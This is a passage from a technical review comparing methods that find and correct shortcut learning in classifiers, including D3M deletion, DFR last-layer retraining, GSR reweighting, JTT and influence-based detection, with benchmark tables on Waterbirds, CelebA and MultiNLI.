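| JTT | validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| DFR | validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
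| D3M | validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Group resampling | training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| Group subsampling | training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| GroupDRO | training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

D3M raised worst-group accuracy over standard training by between 9 and 44 points. Among the methods that do without training group labels, it came first on every task except Waterbirds. It also matched or beat both forms of balancing throughout, although they use labels that D3M does not need. GroupDRO was slightly ahead on hair color and MultiNLI. (The paper's appendix gives D3M's MultiNLI result as 75.46 rather than 76.0, which does not change its rank.)

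How much this proves depends on how well Jain and colleagues ran the competing methods. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced DFR and list results for most of the same methods with a larger network, ResNet-50. The comparison with Jain and colleagues' ResNet-18 looks like this:

| Method | Waterbirds, Jain and colleagues | Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues | CelebA hair, Jain and colleagues | CelebA hair, Kirichenko and colleagues |
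|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.9 | 74.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| JTT | 63.6 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Group subsampling | 85.5 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 85.6 |
| GroupDRO | 72.5 | 91.4 | 90.6 | 88.9 |
| DFR | 89.0 | 92.9 | 88.4 | 88.3 |

The hair color results agree within three points, but on Waterbirds, JTT and GroupDRO did about 20 points worse in Jain and colleagues' experiments. The smaller network explains part of the difference, but the training settings may explain more. Jain and colleagues trained these two methods with a tenth of the learning rate they used for D3M and for at most 20 passes through the data, or about 3,000 small updates. GroupDRO may not have had time to converge.

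On MultiNLI, the figures for JTT, GroupDRO and DFR match those of Kirichenko and colleagues to the decimal. Jain and colleagues probably copied them from the literature, so D3M's margin over DFR on this task comes from comparing two different experimental setups. The comparison on the hair color task is the best checked, and there D3M performs about as well as the strongest methods.

On Waterbirds, D3M raised worst-group accuracy from 57.9% to 87.2%. Kumar reports that rebalancing with the true group labels raised it from nearly the same baseline, 57.3%, to 85.8%. D3M therefore did at least as well as rebalancing, without information about which training images were the counterexamples.

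The gains outweighed any losses in other groups. Balanced accuracy, which averages the groups' accuracies with equal weight, rose on all four tasks: from 78.0% to 81.1% on age, from 82.6% to 91.1% on hair color, from 83.4% to 91.5% on Waterbirds and from 80.9% to 81.5% on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, D3M also exceeded DFR's balanced accuracy of 90.9%. A developer whose users resemble the training data would also want to know the accuracy weighted by each group's share of that data, which can fall while balanced accuracy rises.

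Jain and colleagues also tried D3M on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took four classes in which a variant of D3M that needs no group labels had suggested a shortcut, and sorted the images into groups by hand. Tench, for example, are fish that often appear in an angler's hands, so they split the tench images by whether a person appeared. Accuracy on the worse group rose from 22.6% to 52.4% for red wolves, from 35.6% to 51.9% for strawberries, from 63.6% to 79.5% for cauliflowers and from 78.1% to 86.9% for tench. Accuracy over all of ImageNet fell by less than 0.3 points. This is weak evidence that the repair is harmless, since each class has only 50 of the 50,000 test images.

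### Ten thousand deletions instead of thirty thousand

The age task gives the clearest view of which examples D3M deletes and how many. Its training set has about 40,000 majority examples, which are young women and old men, and 10,000 minority examples, which are old women and young men. Balancing has to delete 30,000 majority images. Jain and colleagues deleted images in order of their alignment scores, starting with the most negative, and retrained at many points along the way. About 10,000 deletions were enough to remove most of the failure. (Elsewhere they write that D3M deletes 2.4 times fewer images than balancing, or about 12,500. That is presumably where the cutoff at zero falls, since it overshoots the best number.)

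D3M could beat balancing for two reasons. It leaves about 40,000 images to learn from instead of 20,000, and it may choose more harmful images to delete. To separate these explanations, Jain and colleagues also deleted increasing numbers of majority images at random. Random deletion used the training group labels, which D3M lacks, but D3M still improved worst-group accuracy with fewer deletions. If the majority images were interchangeable, the choice among them would not have mattered. This is the strongest evidence for the method, because it shows that the scores carry information beyond which group an image belongs to.

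Jain and colleagues describe the harmful images as a small number of examples. There are 10,000 of them, which is small compared with 30,000 but still a fifth of the training set. No developer could inspect that many images one by one before agreeing to delete them.

### Mislabeled faces and harmful ones

Jain and colleagues used CelebA's other annotations, such as hair color and eyeglasses, to find out what the harmful images had in common. They combined each annotation with each age label and averaged the alignment scores within each combination. The five combinations with the most negative averages were young people with gray hair, young people with blond hair, and old people with a five o'clock shadow, bushy eyebrows or sideburns.

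They then deleted these five subpopulations entirely, including images whose individual scores were positive, and retrained. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 68.4%. D3M's image-by-image deletion had reached 75.6%, so deleting five easily described categories achieved about 60% of the gain. This cruder version is attractive in practice because a developer can look at a sample from each category and judge whether deleting the category makes sense.

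The labeling errors among the flagged images suggest that D3M may just be finding mislabeled images that happen to hurt the worst group, which would have little to do with the shortcut. For instance, a thirty-year-old man with stubble might be labeled "old". The image would teach the network that men who look thirty are old, so deleting it would help young men, one of the two minority groups.

An image with the wrong hair color annotation may well have the right age label and still do harm. If a network learns from young women with platinum hair that pale hair goes with "young", it will probably do worse on old women with gray hair. The network can also learn from a correctly labeled old man with bushy eyebrows that a typically male feature means "old", which would hurt its accuracy on young men. On this account, the images do harm because they tie the shortcut to the label, so relabeling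 them would not help.

Correcting the age labels in the five categories and retraining with those images still in the training set could distinguish the two accounts. If most of the 11.7-point gain remained, wrong labels were the main problem. A second test would be to delete an equal number of random majority images, because removing majority images can help by itself.

The experiments support a narrower claim than the one in *Better than Balancing*, an earlier account that describes the approach as "directly targeting the root causes of the bias". Deleting the images and retraining raised worst-group accuracy, so in that sense the images as a set were responsible for part of the failure. But this doesn't show that the new network relies less on the shortcut. It might instead have become better at recognizing age, which would also raise accuracy on the groups where gender is a misleading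 cue.

Kirichenko and colleagues measured reliance on the shortcut more directly. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with the usual 95% correlation, then tested it on ordinary test images and on images of the birds against a plain gray background. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary images and 93.7% on gray, so the misleading backgrounds accounted for most of the errors. A network trained on data without the correlation scored 91.9% and 94.7%, a much smaller gap. Running both tests on a network trained after D3M's deletions would show whether deletion weakens the shortcut or merely compensates for it.

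### Training on the labeled validation images instead

D3M requires validation images with group labels, and a developer who has them could simply train on them. Kirichenko and colleagues make this argument about the field in general. In their view, someone with group-labeled data should use it to find a better model and not only to choose settings. DFR is their way of doing so:

1. Train a network on the whole training set in the ordinary way.
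2. Discard its last layer, which turns the detected features into a label, and freeze all the others.
3. Draw a subset of the validation images with equal numbers from each group, and fit a new last layer to it by logistic regression.
4. Repeat the third step with ten random subsets and average the resulting weights.

On Waterbirds, each subset contains 133 images per group, or 532 in all. This is enough because the network has already learned to recognize birds, as its 93.7% accuracy on the gray backgrounds shows, and the last layer merely puts too much weight on the background features. Fitting a new last layer takes minutes, whereas D3M requires TRAK scores from 100 networks and then another full training run.

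DFR also did better on Waterbirds, with 89.0% against D3M's 87.2%. Jain and colleagues argue that the dataset favors DFR, because DFR trains directly on a validation set with 133 waterbirds on land, while methods that train only on the training set have 56.

Later evidence supports this reply. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that the method's success depended mainly on how evenly the held-out data represented the groups. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that retraining the last layer corrects a distortion in how networks represent their own training images. When the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training set, retraining the last layer did not improve on standard training. They also note that Waterbirds is the only one of their four benchmarks whose held-out data follows a different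 distribution from the training data.

The 133 images also help D3M, which uses them as queries, because an average over 133 queries is less noisy than one over the 14 that a random held-out sample would contain. A fair comparison would give both methods a validation set with the same group mix as the training set and would vary its size. DFR would then have to fit its last layer to about 14 images per group, while D3M would still train on nearly all the training data and would only have less reliable scores.

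*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on how DFR copes with scarce data. It compared correction methods on training sets of only 800 to 1,205 images. GroupDRO generally corrected the failure more than DFR, even though both had the same number of minority examples. One explanation in the study is that GroupDRO used the entire training set, while DFR used only a small subset. D3M also uses most of the training set, so it might share this advantage. The study also found that GroupDRO's gains for minority groups came with lower confidence, and sometimes lower accuracy, on majority groups.

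On the tasks other than Waterbirds, D3M beat DFR by 5.2 points on age, 1.6 on hair color and about 1 on MultiNLI. The large margin on age may be due to poor features. Jain and colleagues trained this network from random weights for at most five passes, so it may have learned too little about age for DFR's new last layer to use. D3M retrains all layers, so it can change the features. However, the hair color network also started from random weights, and its margin was small.

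Another advantage of D3M is that it produces a dataset. A developer who pays an outside service to train a model may be unable to replace its last layer but can still upload a cleaned training set. However, to calculate the scores, the code that Jain and colleagues released takes a model, its saved checkpoints, both datasets and the group memberships as input. The developer therefore has to train their own networks first, and the method works only if the images that harm those networks also harm the service's model.

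### From deleting to weighting

The choice between attribution and training on the labeled images is not as stark as the rivalry of D3M and DFR makes it look. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, combine the two in a method called GSR. They train a network on 90% of the training set and use the remaining 10%, which has no group labels, to refit the last layer. Half of the labeled validation images serve as queries. In each round, the procedure

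- fits the last layer to the 10% with the current weights,
- estimates each example's influence on every validation group, with more emphasis on groups that have a high loss,
- raises the weights of helpful examples and lowers those of harmful ones, down to a minimum of zero.

An example with zero weight is in effect deleted, so GSR includes deletion as a special case. It also avoids two of D3M's approximations. The regularized loss of the last layer has a single minimum, so the influence function gives the exact rate at which a small change in weight alters the group's loss. GSR also recalculates the scores in every round, so it does not have to extrapolate from one set of scores to thousands of simultaneous deletions.

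In a comparison with DFR on the same amount of group-labeled data, Qiao and colleagues obtained these worst-group accuracies in percent:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA hair | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 81.5 |
| GSR | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 82.5 |
| GSR without the Hessian | 87.5 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 79.4 |

CivilComments is a task of detecting toxic online comments. GSR, which uses the labeled images as queries, scored one point higher on average than DFR, which trains on them, although DFR still did better on hair color. The quality of the attribution mattered more than this difference, since GSR fell behind DFR without the Hessian. The comparison does not include D3M, whose published results come from its inventors' own experiments. GSR also reduces average accuracy, as Qiao and colleagues acknowledge.

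GSR's final weights support the premise that examples within a group are not interchangeable. On Waterbirds, weights varied widely within each group, although the five highest-weighted images were all minority examples and the five lowest-weighted were all majority examples. The groups' total weights were also unequal for the best models.

Qiao and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to 40% of the class labels in the 10% of the data they used for refitting, while leaving the validation labels intact. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. Almost all mislabeled minority images got weights near zero, while most correctly labeled ones got high weights. Loss alone cannot distinguish the two, but their influence on correctly labeled validation images can. Training on an albatross in a forest helps the model classify other waterbirds on land, whereas training on a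 towhee mislabeled "waterbird" makes it worse at classifying them.

However, random flips are an easier problem than the errors already in Waterbirds. Those errors depend on the species name, so mislabeled towhees can also appear among the queries, and both GSR and D3M might then keep those in the training set. Limited labeling effort should therefore go to the validation set first, as Qiao and colleagues recommend.

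A 2026 method from Jo and colleagues reweights training images without attribution. They use the same kind of labeled validation data to build a reference set in which minority groups make up a large share. They then measure how closely each training image matches this set, using distances between features from a pretrained network, and give more weight to images that match well. They compare images only within the same class, because otherwise a landbird on water could match a waterbird on water through the shared background. The calculation takes seconds, and the method then needs only one ordinary training run. Jo and colleagues report state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks, including cases where the wrong labels are concentrated in minority groups. If simple distances identify useful examples as well as influence does, training 100 networks is hard to justify when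 the only goal is to repair the model.

All these methods also depend on the groups the developer chose. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that the success of several repair methods, including JTT, depended on this choice. It also found that an accuracy gap between two groups was not enough reason to base the repair on them, and that the best way to help one set of groups is sometimes to use a different set for the repair. In D3M, the groups determine which scores enter each average and how much each average counts. A division that misses the real shortcut could therefore lead D3M to delete examples that the model needs.

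## The case for finding and reweighting the rare counterexamples

D3M mostly removes majority examples. The rival approach is to find the minority examples, such as the 240 in Waterbirds, and give them more weight. In the ten-example regression, the single minority example had 87 times as much effect on the minority prediction as any majority example, so giving such examples a little more weight should help a lot. A developer could also review 240 images in an afternoon, but not the 10,000 examples D3M deletes.

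Counterexamples are hard to find without group labels. Most methods look for signs that the network fits an image later, or less securely, than others.

### Upweighting what an early model gets wrong

*Just Train Twice* (JTT) set the pattern in 2021. It has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop after T passes through the data, before it has memorized the counterexamples.
2. Collect the training images that this network still misclassifies. They form the error set E.
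3. Train a second network with λ times as much weight on the error set, minimizing

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA hair color, from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI, and from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments.

The error set was a rough match for the minority examples. The paper gives the rate at which each Waterbirds group appears in it, which implies approximately these numbers:

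| Group | Training images | Images in the error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 |

Fewer than half of the images in the error set are minority examples, and about half of all minority examples are missing from it. The largest group in the set is waterbirds on water, for which the shortcut works. Just Train Twice suggests that the early network misclassified them because only 23% of the training images are labeled "waterbird". Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Some of JTT's success therefore comes from correcting the class imbalance rather than from finding counterexamples.

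The experimenters also replaced every image in the error set with a random image from the same group, and accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. They concluded that the error set's group composition matters and the individual images do not. That conclusion seems to conflict with the D3M experiments, in which the choice among majority images made a clear difference. But the swap could hardly change which images of waterbirds on land were included, since the error set already contained 49 of the 56 such images.

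JTT also depends on stopping the first network at the right time. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes worked well, and accuracy dropped outside this range. As on CelebA, JTT needed group labels on the validation images. Choosing the settings by average accuracy instead reduced the result from 86.7% to 62.5%. With only 119 labeled images, JTT still reached 86.9%, but with half as many it reached 76.0%.

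### Why wrong labels are easier to find than counterexamples

Self-influence is the attribution score most often used to find unusual training examples. It is the influence formula with the training example as its own query:

$$s_i = \nabla\ell_i^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

It estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if the network had trained without that example. A photograph of a dog labeled "cat" should score high, because no other image would lead the network to classify it as a cat.

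This works fairly well for wrong labels. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, flipped 20% of the labels in one class of handwritten digits and detected nearly 90% of the errors. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, compared self-influence with three signals that use a validation set. Self-influence was best at finding label errors spread evenly over the classes, but did much worse when the errors were few or confined to one class.

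Counterexamples to a shortcut are harder to find. Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, ranked training examples by self-influence and selected the top-ranked ones, taking as many as there were minority examples. Precision, the share of selected examples that were minority examples, was mostly below 25%. That is well above chance in datasets with 0.5% to 5% minority examples, but if the selected examples were upweighted, more than three-quarters of them would usually be majority examples.

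Their explanation is that a counterexample contradicts only part of what the network has learned. A seagull in a desert still looks like a seagull, so a network that relies partly on the bird can classify the image using what it learned from other seagulls. A wrong label contradicts what the network has learned about both the bird and the background.

The regression from earlier shows the effect if it gains an eleventh example, with the features of a majority example but the wrong target, −1. For squared error, self-influence is the squared error times the leverage, $s_i = r_i^2 h_i$. The table compares the original core feature of 0.5 with a stronger one of 1, which the model can use more easily:

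| Self-influence of | Core feature 0.5 | Core feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each correctly labeled majority example | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| The minority example | 0.282 | 0.074 |
| The mislabeled example | 0.262 | 0.296 |

With the weak core feature, the minority and mislabeled examples score about the same. With the stronger feature, the model predicts the minority example better, and that example's score falls by almost three quarters, while the mislabeled example's score rises slightly. Self-influence therefore becomes worse at identifying counterexamples as the model improves, and a developer who upweights the highest-scoring examples would increasingly reinforce wrong labels.

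Counterexamples also resemble each other, unlike scattered label errors. Myrtakis and colleagues tested whether the signals could find clusters of unusual examples, such as a class they had made rare, though they did not test shortcuts. In datasets with more than two classes, all four signals failed almost completely. Self-influence did much better when the researchers calculated it from only the first pass through the data, and on one dataset it found every example of the rare class.

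### A detector trained to rely on the shortcut

Jung and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that the network used for detection should know as little as possible about the core feature. They call their score bias-conditioned self-influence, and the full method works as follows:

1. Train a small network for only five passes, with a loss that exaggerates the shortcut.
2. Compute self-influence using the last layer only, and list the 100 highest-scoring images in each class.
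3. Do this three times from different random starting weights, and keep only the images that appear on all three lists.
4. Take the fully trained model that needs repair and fine-tune all its layers for 100 small updates on the selected images, mixed with random other training images at a tenth of the weight.

The loss in the first step is generalized cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. If q is 0.7, an image with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of that gradient and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%. Early in training, most images the network classifies correctly fit the shortcut, so these images dominate what it learns next.

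The third step matters a lot when counterexamples are scarce. One test used a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class usually comes with one type of image corruption, such as fog or frost. At the most extreme setting, about 225 of the 45,000 training images were counterexamples. A single list of 1,000 images contained about 133 of them. Requiring agreement across three runs cut the list to about 202 images, of which 92 were counterexamples. This removed about 750 images that didn't belong on the list, but also dropped about 40 counterexamples.

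The next table gives the precision of the final selection and the accuracy before and after fine-tuning, all in percent. Colored MNIST contains digits whose color usually matches the label. Biased FFHQ contains faces labeled by age, with gender as the shortcut, and NICO contains animals in typical surroundings. Accuracy means worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, minority accuracy for Biased FFHQ, and accuracy on an unbiased test set for the others.

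| Dataset | Minority share | Precision | Standard training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5 | 68.2 | 71.8 | 75.9 |
| Colored MNIST | 5 | 73.2 | 96.3 | 96.8 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 45.6 | 20.5 | 26.6 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2 | 86.1 | 29.0 | 40.8 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5 | 96.6 | 40.2 | 49.3 |
| Biased FFHQ | 0.5 | 66.3 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| Waterbirds | 5 | 64.3 | 68.7 | 87.6 |
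| NICO | varies | 94.0 | 39.6 | 43.5 |

Accuracy improved in every case, but high precision did not guarantee a large gain. Fine-tuning helped most on Waterbirds, even though a third of the selected images were not counterexamples. On corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed below 50% even when nearly all the selected images were counterexamples. Finding counterexamples only helps if the network can learn the core feature from them, which is probably easier on Waterbirds because networks there usually start from pretrained weights.

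How much the special loss helps is uncertain. In a direct comparison on colored MNIST with 0.5% minority examples, it raised the precision of a single ranking from 31.9% to 92.1%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 with the same share of minority examples, it lowered precision from 63.3% to 38.3%. On Waterbirds, using the ordinary loss instead of the special loss for detection lowered final accuracy by only about one point, in a test that started from a model already repaired by another method.

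The method takes little compute compared with D3M's 100 networks. Detection and fine-tuning on corrupted CIFAR-10 took 12.5 minutes, while one ordinary training run took 22.6. The method also lowers accuracy only slightly when there is no shortcut to repair, from 76.0% to 73.6% on a version of CIFAR-10 without the correlation.

### Blurring the image after training

An early checkpoint is useful because a finished network may have memorized every training image, leaving no errors to detect. Kumar argues that memorized images can still be recognized, because a network fits them less securely than images that follow a shared rule. The test blurs each training image and checks whether the finished network changes its prediction. It doesn't require computing gradients or choosing when to stop training.

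Blurring changed the prediction for 69.6% of waterbirds on land and 70.7% of landbirds on water, but for only 3.5% of waterbirds on water and 7.3% of landbirds on land. The low rates in these last two groups still produced many false alarms because the groups are so large. Of the 462 images the test flagged, 169 were minority examples, a precision of 36.6%.

Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained with all four sets sampled equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

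According to Kumar, the false alarms do little harm, because upweighting a majority image is less harmful than missing a minority one. The results for the two minority groups suggest that the false alarms matter more than that. About half of the flagged waterbirds are on land, so equal sampling raises that group from 1.2% of the training data to about 13%. Only a third of the flagged landbirds are on water, and their group rises from 3.8% to about 9%. Accuracy improved by 23.5 points on waterbirds on land, compared with 28.5 with true labels, but by only 3.2 points on landbirds on water, compared with 11.9.

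The test also assumes that the shortcut survives the blur. Kumar set the blur to destroy fine detail while preserving coarse structure and color, so it removes much of the bird and leaves the water or forest recognizable. If a prediction changes, the network may therefore have been using the bird, whether or not it had memorized the image. If the shortcut were a small watermark, the same blur would erase it, and predictions might change on the majority images instead. The test has so far covered only one dataset, with one training run and one blur setting.

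Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, avoid memorized predictions in another way, by training two networks on random halves of the data and using each to predict the labels of the other half. A network cannot have memorized examples it was not trained on, so if it relies on the background, it will misclassify an albatross in a forest even late in training. They use these held-out predictions to correct the training of a third network, which reached 88.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without group labels.

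The correction adds the logarithm of the held-out probabilities to the third network's outputs during training. If the held-out prediction for the albatross is 95% "landbird", the correct answer starts with a disadvantage of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, which the third network can only overcome by using something other than the background. For a gull at sea, the same term favors the correct answer, so the network learns little from that image.

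### Separate scores for the bird and the background

Each of these signals produces one number per image, which mixes two kinds of difficulty. An image can have a high loss because the background is misleading or because the bird is hard to recognize. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) shows mathematically why the background dominates at first.

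They consider a very wide network in which separate parts process the core feature and the shortcut, with strengths β_c and β_s. A fraction α of the training examples are majority examples. At the start of training, every example pushes the core part in the right direction, so its contribution to the correct answer grows at the rate β_c/2. For the shortcut, the majority pushes one way and the minority pushes the other, which leaves a net rate of β_s(2α − 1)/2. On a minority example the shortcut works against the correct answer, so its margin m changes at the rate

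$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{1}{2}\big(\beta_c-\beta_s(2\alpha-1)\big)$$

This is negative whenever

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

which is their condition for simplicity bias. If it holds, the expected margin becomes positive on every majority example and negative on every minority example, no matter how clear the bird is. On Waterbirds α is 0.95, so the shortcut has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. At α = 0.75 it would have to be twice as strong, and in a balanced dataset the condition can never hold. The result covers only the first moments of training in an idealized network.

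Fazla and Hashemi train two networks in sequence to separate the two difficulties. After each pass, they give more weight to the images the first network already fits best, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut. They train the second network with the logarithm of the first one's probabilities added to its outputs, much as Bayat and colleagues do, so it has to learn what the shortcut leaves unexplained. Each image gets two scores. Its average loss over the first network's training measures how poorly the shortcut fits it, and its average loss over the second network's training measures how hard its core feature is.

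They then build a small training set. They first add images with a high shortcut score, which are likely counterexamples, and then fill the remaining places with majority images chosen by core difficulty. They train a new network on this subset in the ordinary way, except that the classes get equal weight. These are the worst-group accuracies, in percent, for subsets of 10% of the data. MetaShift and UrbanCars are two other sets of photographs with misleading surroundings.

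| Training data | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Random 10% | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| 10% balanced with true group labels | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| 10% chosen by the two scores | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

A tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 images, enough for all 240 minority examples and an equal number of majority ones. The 91.9% is therefore mainly evidence that the first score finds the counterexamples. Choosing images at random within the true groups did slightly better than that. The results on colored MNIST and MetaShift are better evidence for the second score, because there the method clearly beat a balanced subset. The smaller training set also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.0% to 92.8%.

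### What influence adds to loss

The two-stage scores use only losses, and they compete well with methods based on influence. The formula for the last layer suggests why the two kinds of score are so similar. The gradient for that layer is the prediction error multiplied by the features h_i that enter it. Without the Hessian, self-influence is therefore

$$s_i=\lVert p_i-y_i\rVert^2\,\lVert h_i\rVert^2$$

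where p_i is the vector of predicted probabilities and y_i has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The first factor is the square of a simple error score known as EL2N, which requires no influence calculation. The Hessian replaces the second factor with something like leverage, which measures how unusual the features are.

Leverage could in principle help to distinguish counterexamples from wrong labels. In the eleven-example regression with the weaker core feature, the mislabeled example has more than four times the squared error of the minority example but only a fifth of the leverage. A large error would suggest a wrong label if the example's features are ordinary (low leverage) and a counterexample if they are unusual (high leverage). Self-influence loses this information because it multiplies squared error by leverage.

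The experiments do not show that the Hessian helps with detection. Jung and colleagues replaced their influence function with TracIn, which sums products of gradients during training and uses no Hessian, and accuracy on Waterbirds rose slightly, from 89.7% to 90.4%. With another approximation that keeps the Hessian, accuracy fell to 71.1%, below the 74.7% of the model they were trying to improve. Their ablations omit the most informative test, which would rank images by the biased network's loss and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

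Error scores alone find counterexamples. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested five scores that developers use to shrink training sets. EL2N and prediction uncertainty identified minority examples substantially better than chance on all five datasets displayed in the paper. Scores based on distances between image features were close to chance on the more realistic datasets.

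But Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that a training subset with a weaker shortcut does not reliably produce a more robust model. In Fazla and Hashemi's experiments, training only on the 10% of images with the highest EL2N scores gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds, about as good as Jung and colleagues' 87.6%. The same selection rule gave 35.2% on MetaShift and 28.5% on UrbanCars, far worse than a random 10%. The hardest images in more realistic data probably include many that are ambiguous or mislabeled. Success on Waterbirds alone is therefore weak evidence for any detection score.

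Influence has a clearer advantage when the queries are correctly labeled validation images, as in Qiao and colleagues' GSR. Self-influence is never negative at an ordinary loss minimum, so it can show that an example is unusual but not whether it helps or harms other images. But GSR requires the group labels that using self-influence was meant to avoid.

### Why the published scores cannot be ranked

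The next table gives each method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent. The last column gives the best result in the same paper from a method that used the true groups of the training images.

| Method | Standard training | With the method | Gain | With true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage loss score | 81.2 | 91.9 | 10.8 | 90.0 |
| Held-out predictions | 66.4 | 88.1 | 21.7 | 86.5 |
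| Bias-conditioned self-influence | 68.7 | 87.6 | 18.9 | not reported |
| D3M | 57.9 | 87.2 | 29.3 | 85.5 |
| JTT | 72.6 | 86.7 | 14.1 | 91.4 |
| Perturbation test | 57.3 | 80.8 | 23.5 | 85.8 |

(For the two-stage score, the last column refers to balanced training on the full dataset.)

The methods rank differently by final accuracy than by gain. The two-stage score has the highest final accuracy but the smallest gain, while the perturbation test has the lowest final accuracy but the second-largest gain. The perturbation test's 80.8% is slightly below what Fazla and Hashemi obtained from standard training with class weights.

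Those class weights explain some of the variation in the baselines. Giving both classes equal total weight raises the share of waterbirds on land in the training objective from 1.2% to 2.5%, without using any information about backgrounds. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that the choice of class-balancing method greatly affects the worst-group accuracy of standard training.

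The rule for choosing the final model matters too. JTT's baseline of 72.6% uses the settings that did best on the worst validation group, so it already benefits from group labels. Jung and colleagues used the network from the last training pass. The networks also differ in size, but that alone does not explain the gap, because Kumar's 57.3% and Kirichenko and colleagues' 74.9% both come from ResNet-50.

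Comparing each method with the true-group result from the same paper removes some of these differences. By that measure, D3M, the held-out predictions and the two-stage score all did slightly better than training with the true groups, while JTT and the perturbation test fell about five points short. But the true-group result also varies between papers. The 91.4% used for JTT comes from GroupDRO, which scored about 20 points lower in the experiments of Jain and colleagues. Ranking the methods would require running them all with the same network, class weights, stopping rule and validation labels, over several random seeds.

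## The case that attribution misses shortcuts nobody suspects

A developer who already suspects a shortcut can use attribution to check for it. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov did this in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. They trained the language model BERT on 10,000 sentence pairs from MultiNLI to decide whether the first sentence entails the second. Earlier research had suggested that such networks just rely on words that the two sentences share.

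For queries they took 30 pairs from HANS, a test set designed around this shortcut. Every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, but only half of the pairs are entailments. For example, "The banker is in a tall building" does not entail "The banker is tall". They calculated the influence of each training pair on each query and fitted the curve

$$o_i \approx a\,s_i^2 + b\,s_i + c$$

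where s_i is the influence score of training pair i and o_i is its word overlap. A positive a means that overlap is highest among the pairs with the strongest influence, whether helpful or harmful. The average a was about 0.0033, both for queries that the network called entailments and for those it did not. For 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs it was only 0.00065. The shortcut was therefore about five times as visible in queries that someone had written to contain it.

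Small changes to a query also changed the results. When the researchers added a negation to the second sentence of the HANS entailments, *a* for word overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005. Negation words, which had been rare in the most influential pairs, became slightly more common.

Han and colleagues warn that finding a feature in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model uses it, because an influential example may share something else with the query. Sindlinger and colleagues control for this by training a second model on a corpus without any examples that have the property, which verifies that the first model learned the property from those examples.

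Reading whole training examples is also slow, and the reader has to guess which words made them influential. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that highlights those words automatically. One version takes the gradient of the influence score with respect to the words of the training example. The researchers tested several versions on film reviews that contained a numerical rating such as 8/10, which a network can use instead of judging the text. The best versions listed a number among the five most important words for at least 98% of the reviews, while the best method that examined only the test review did so for 78%. Other versions did so for only about half of the reviews.

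### Hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In these experiments the researchers chose queries that contained the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when nobody knows which shortcut to look for. In their motivating example, an engineer receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a tag the hospital prints on some images.

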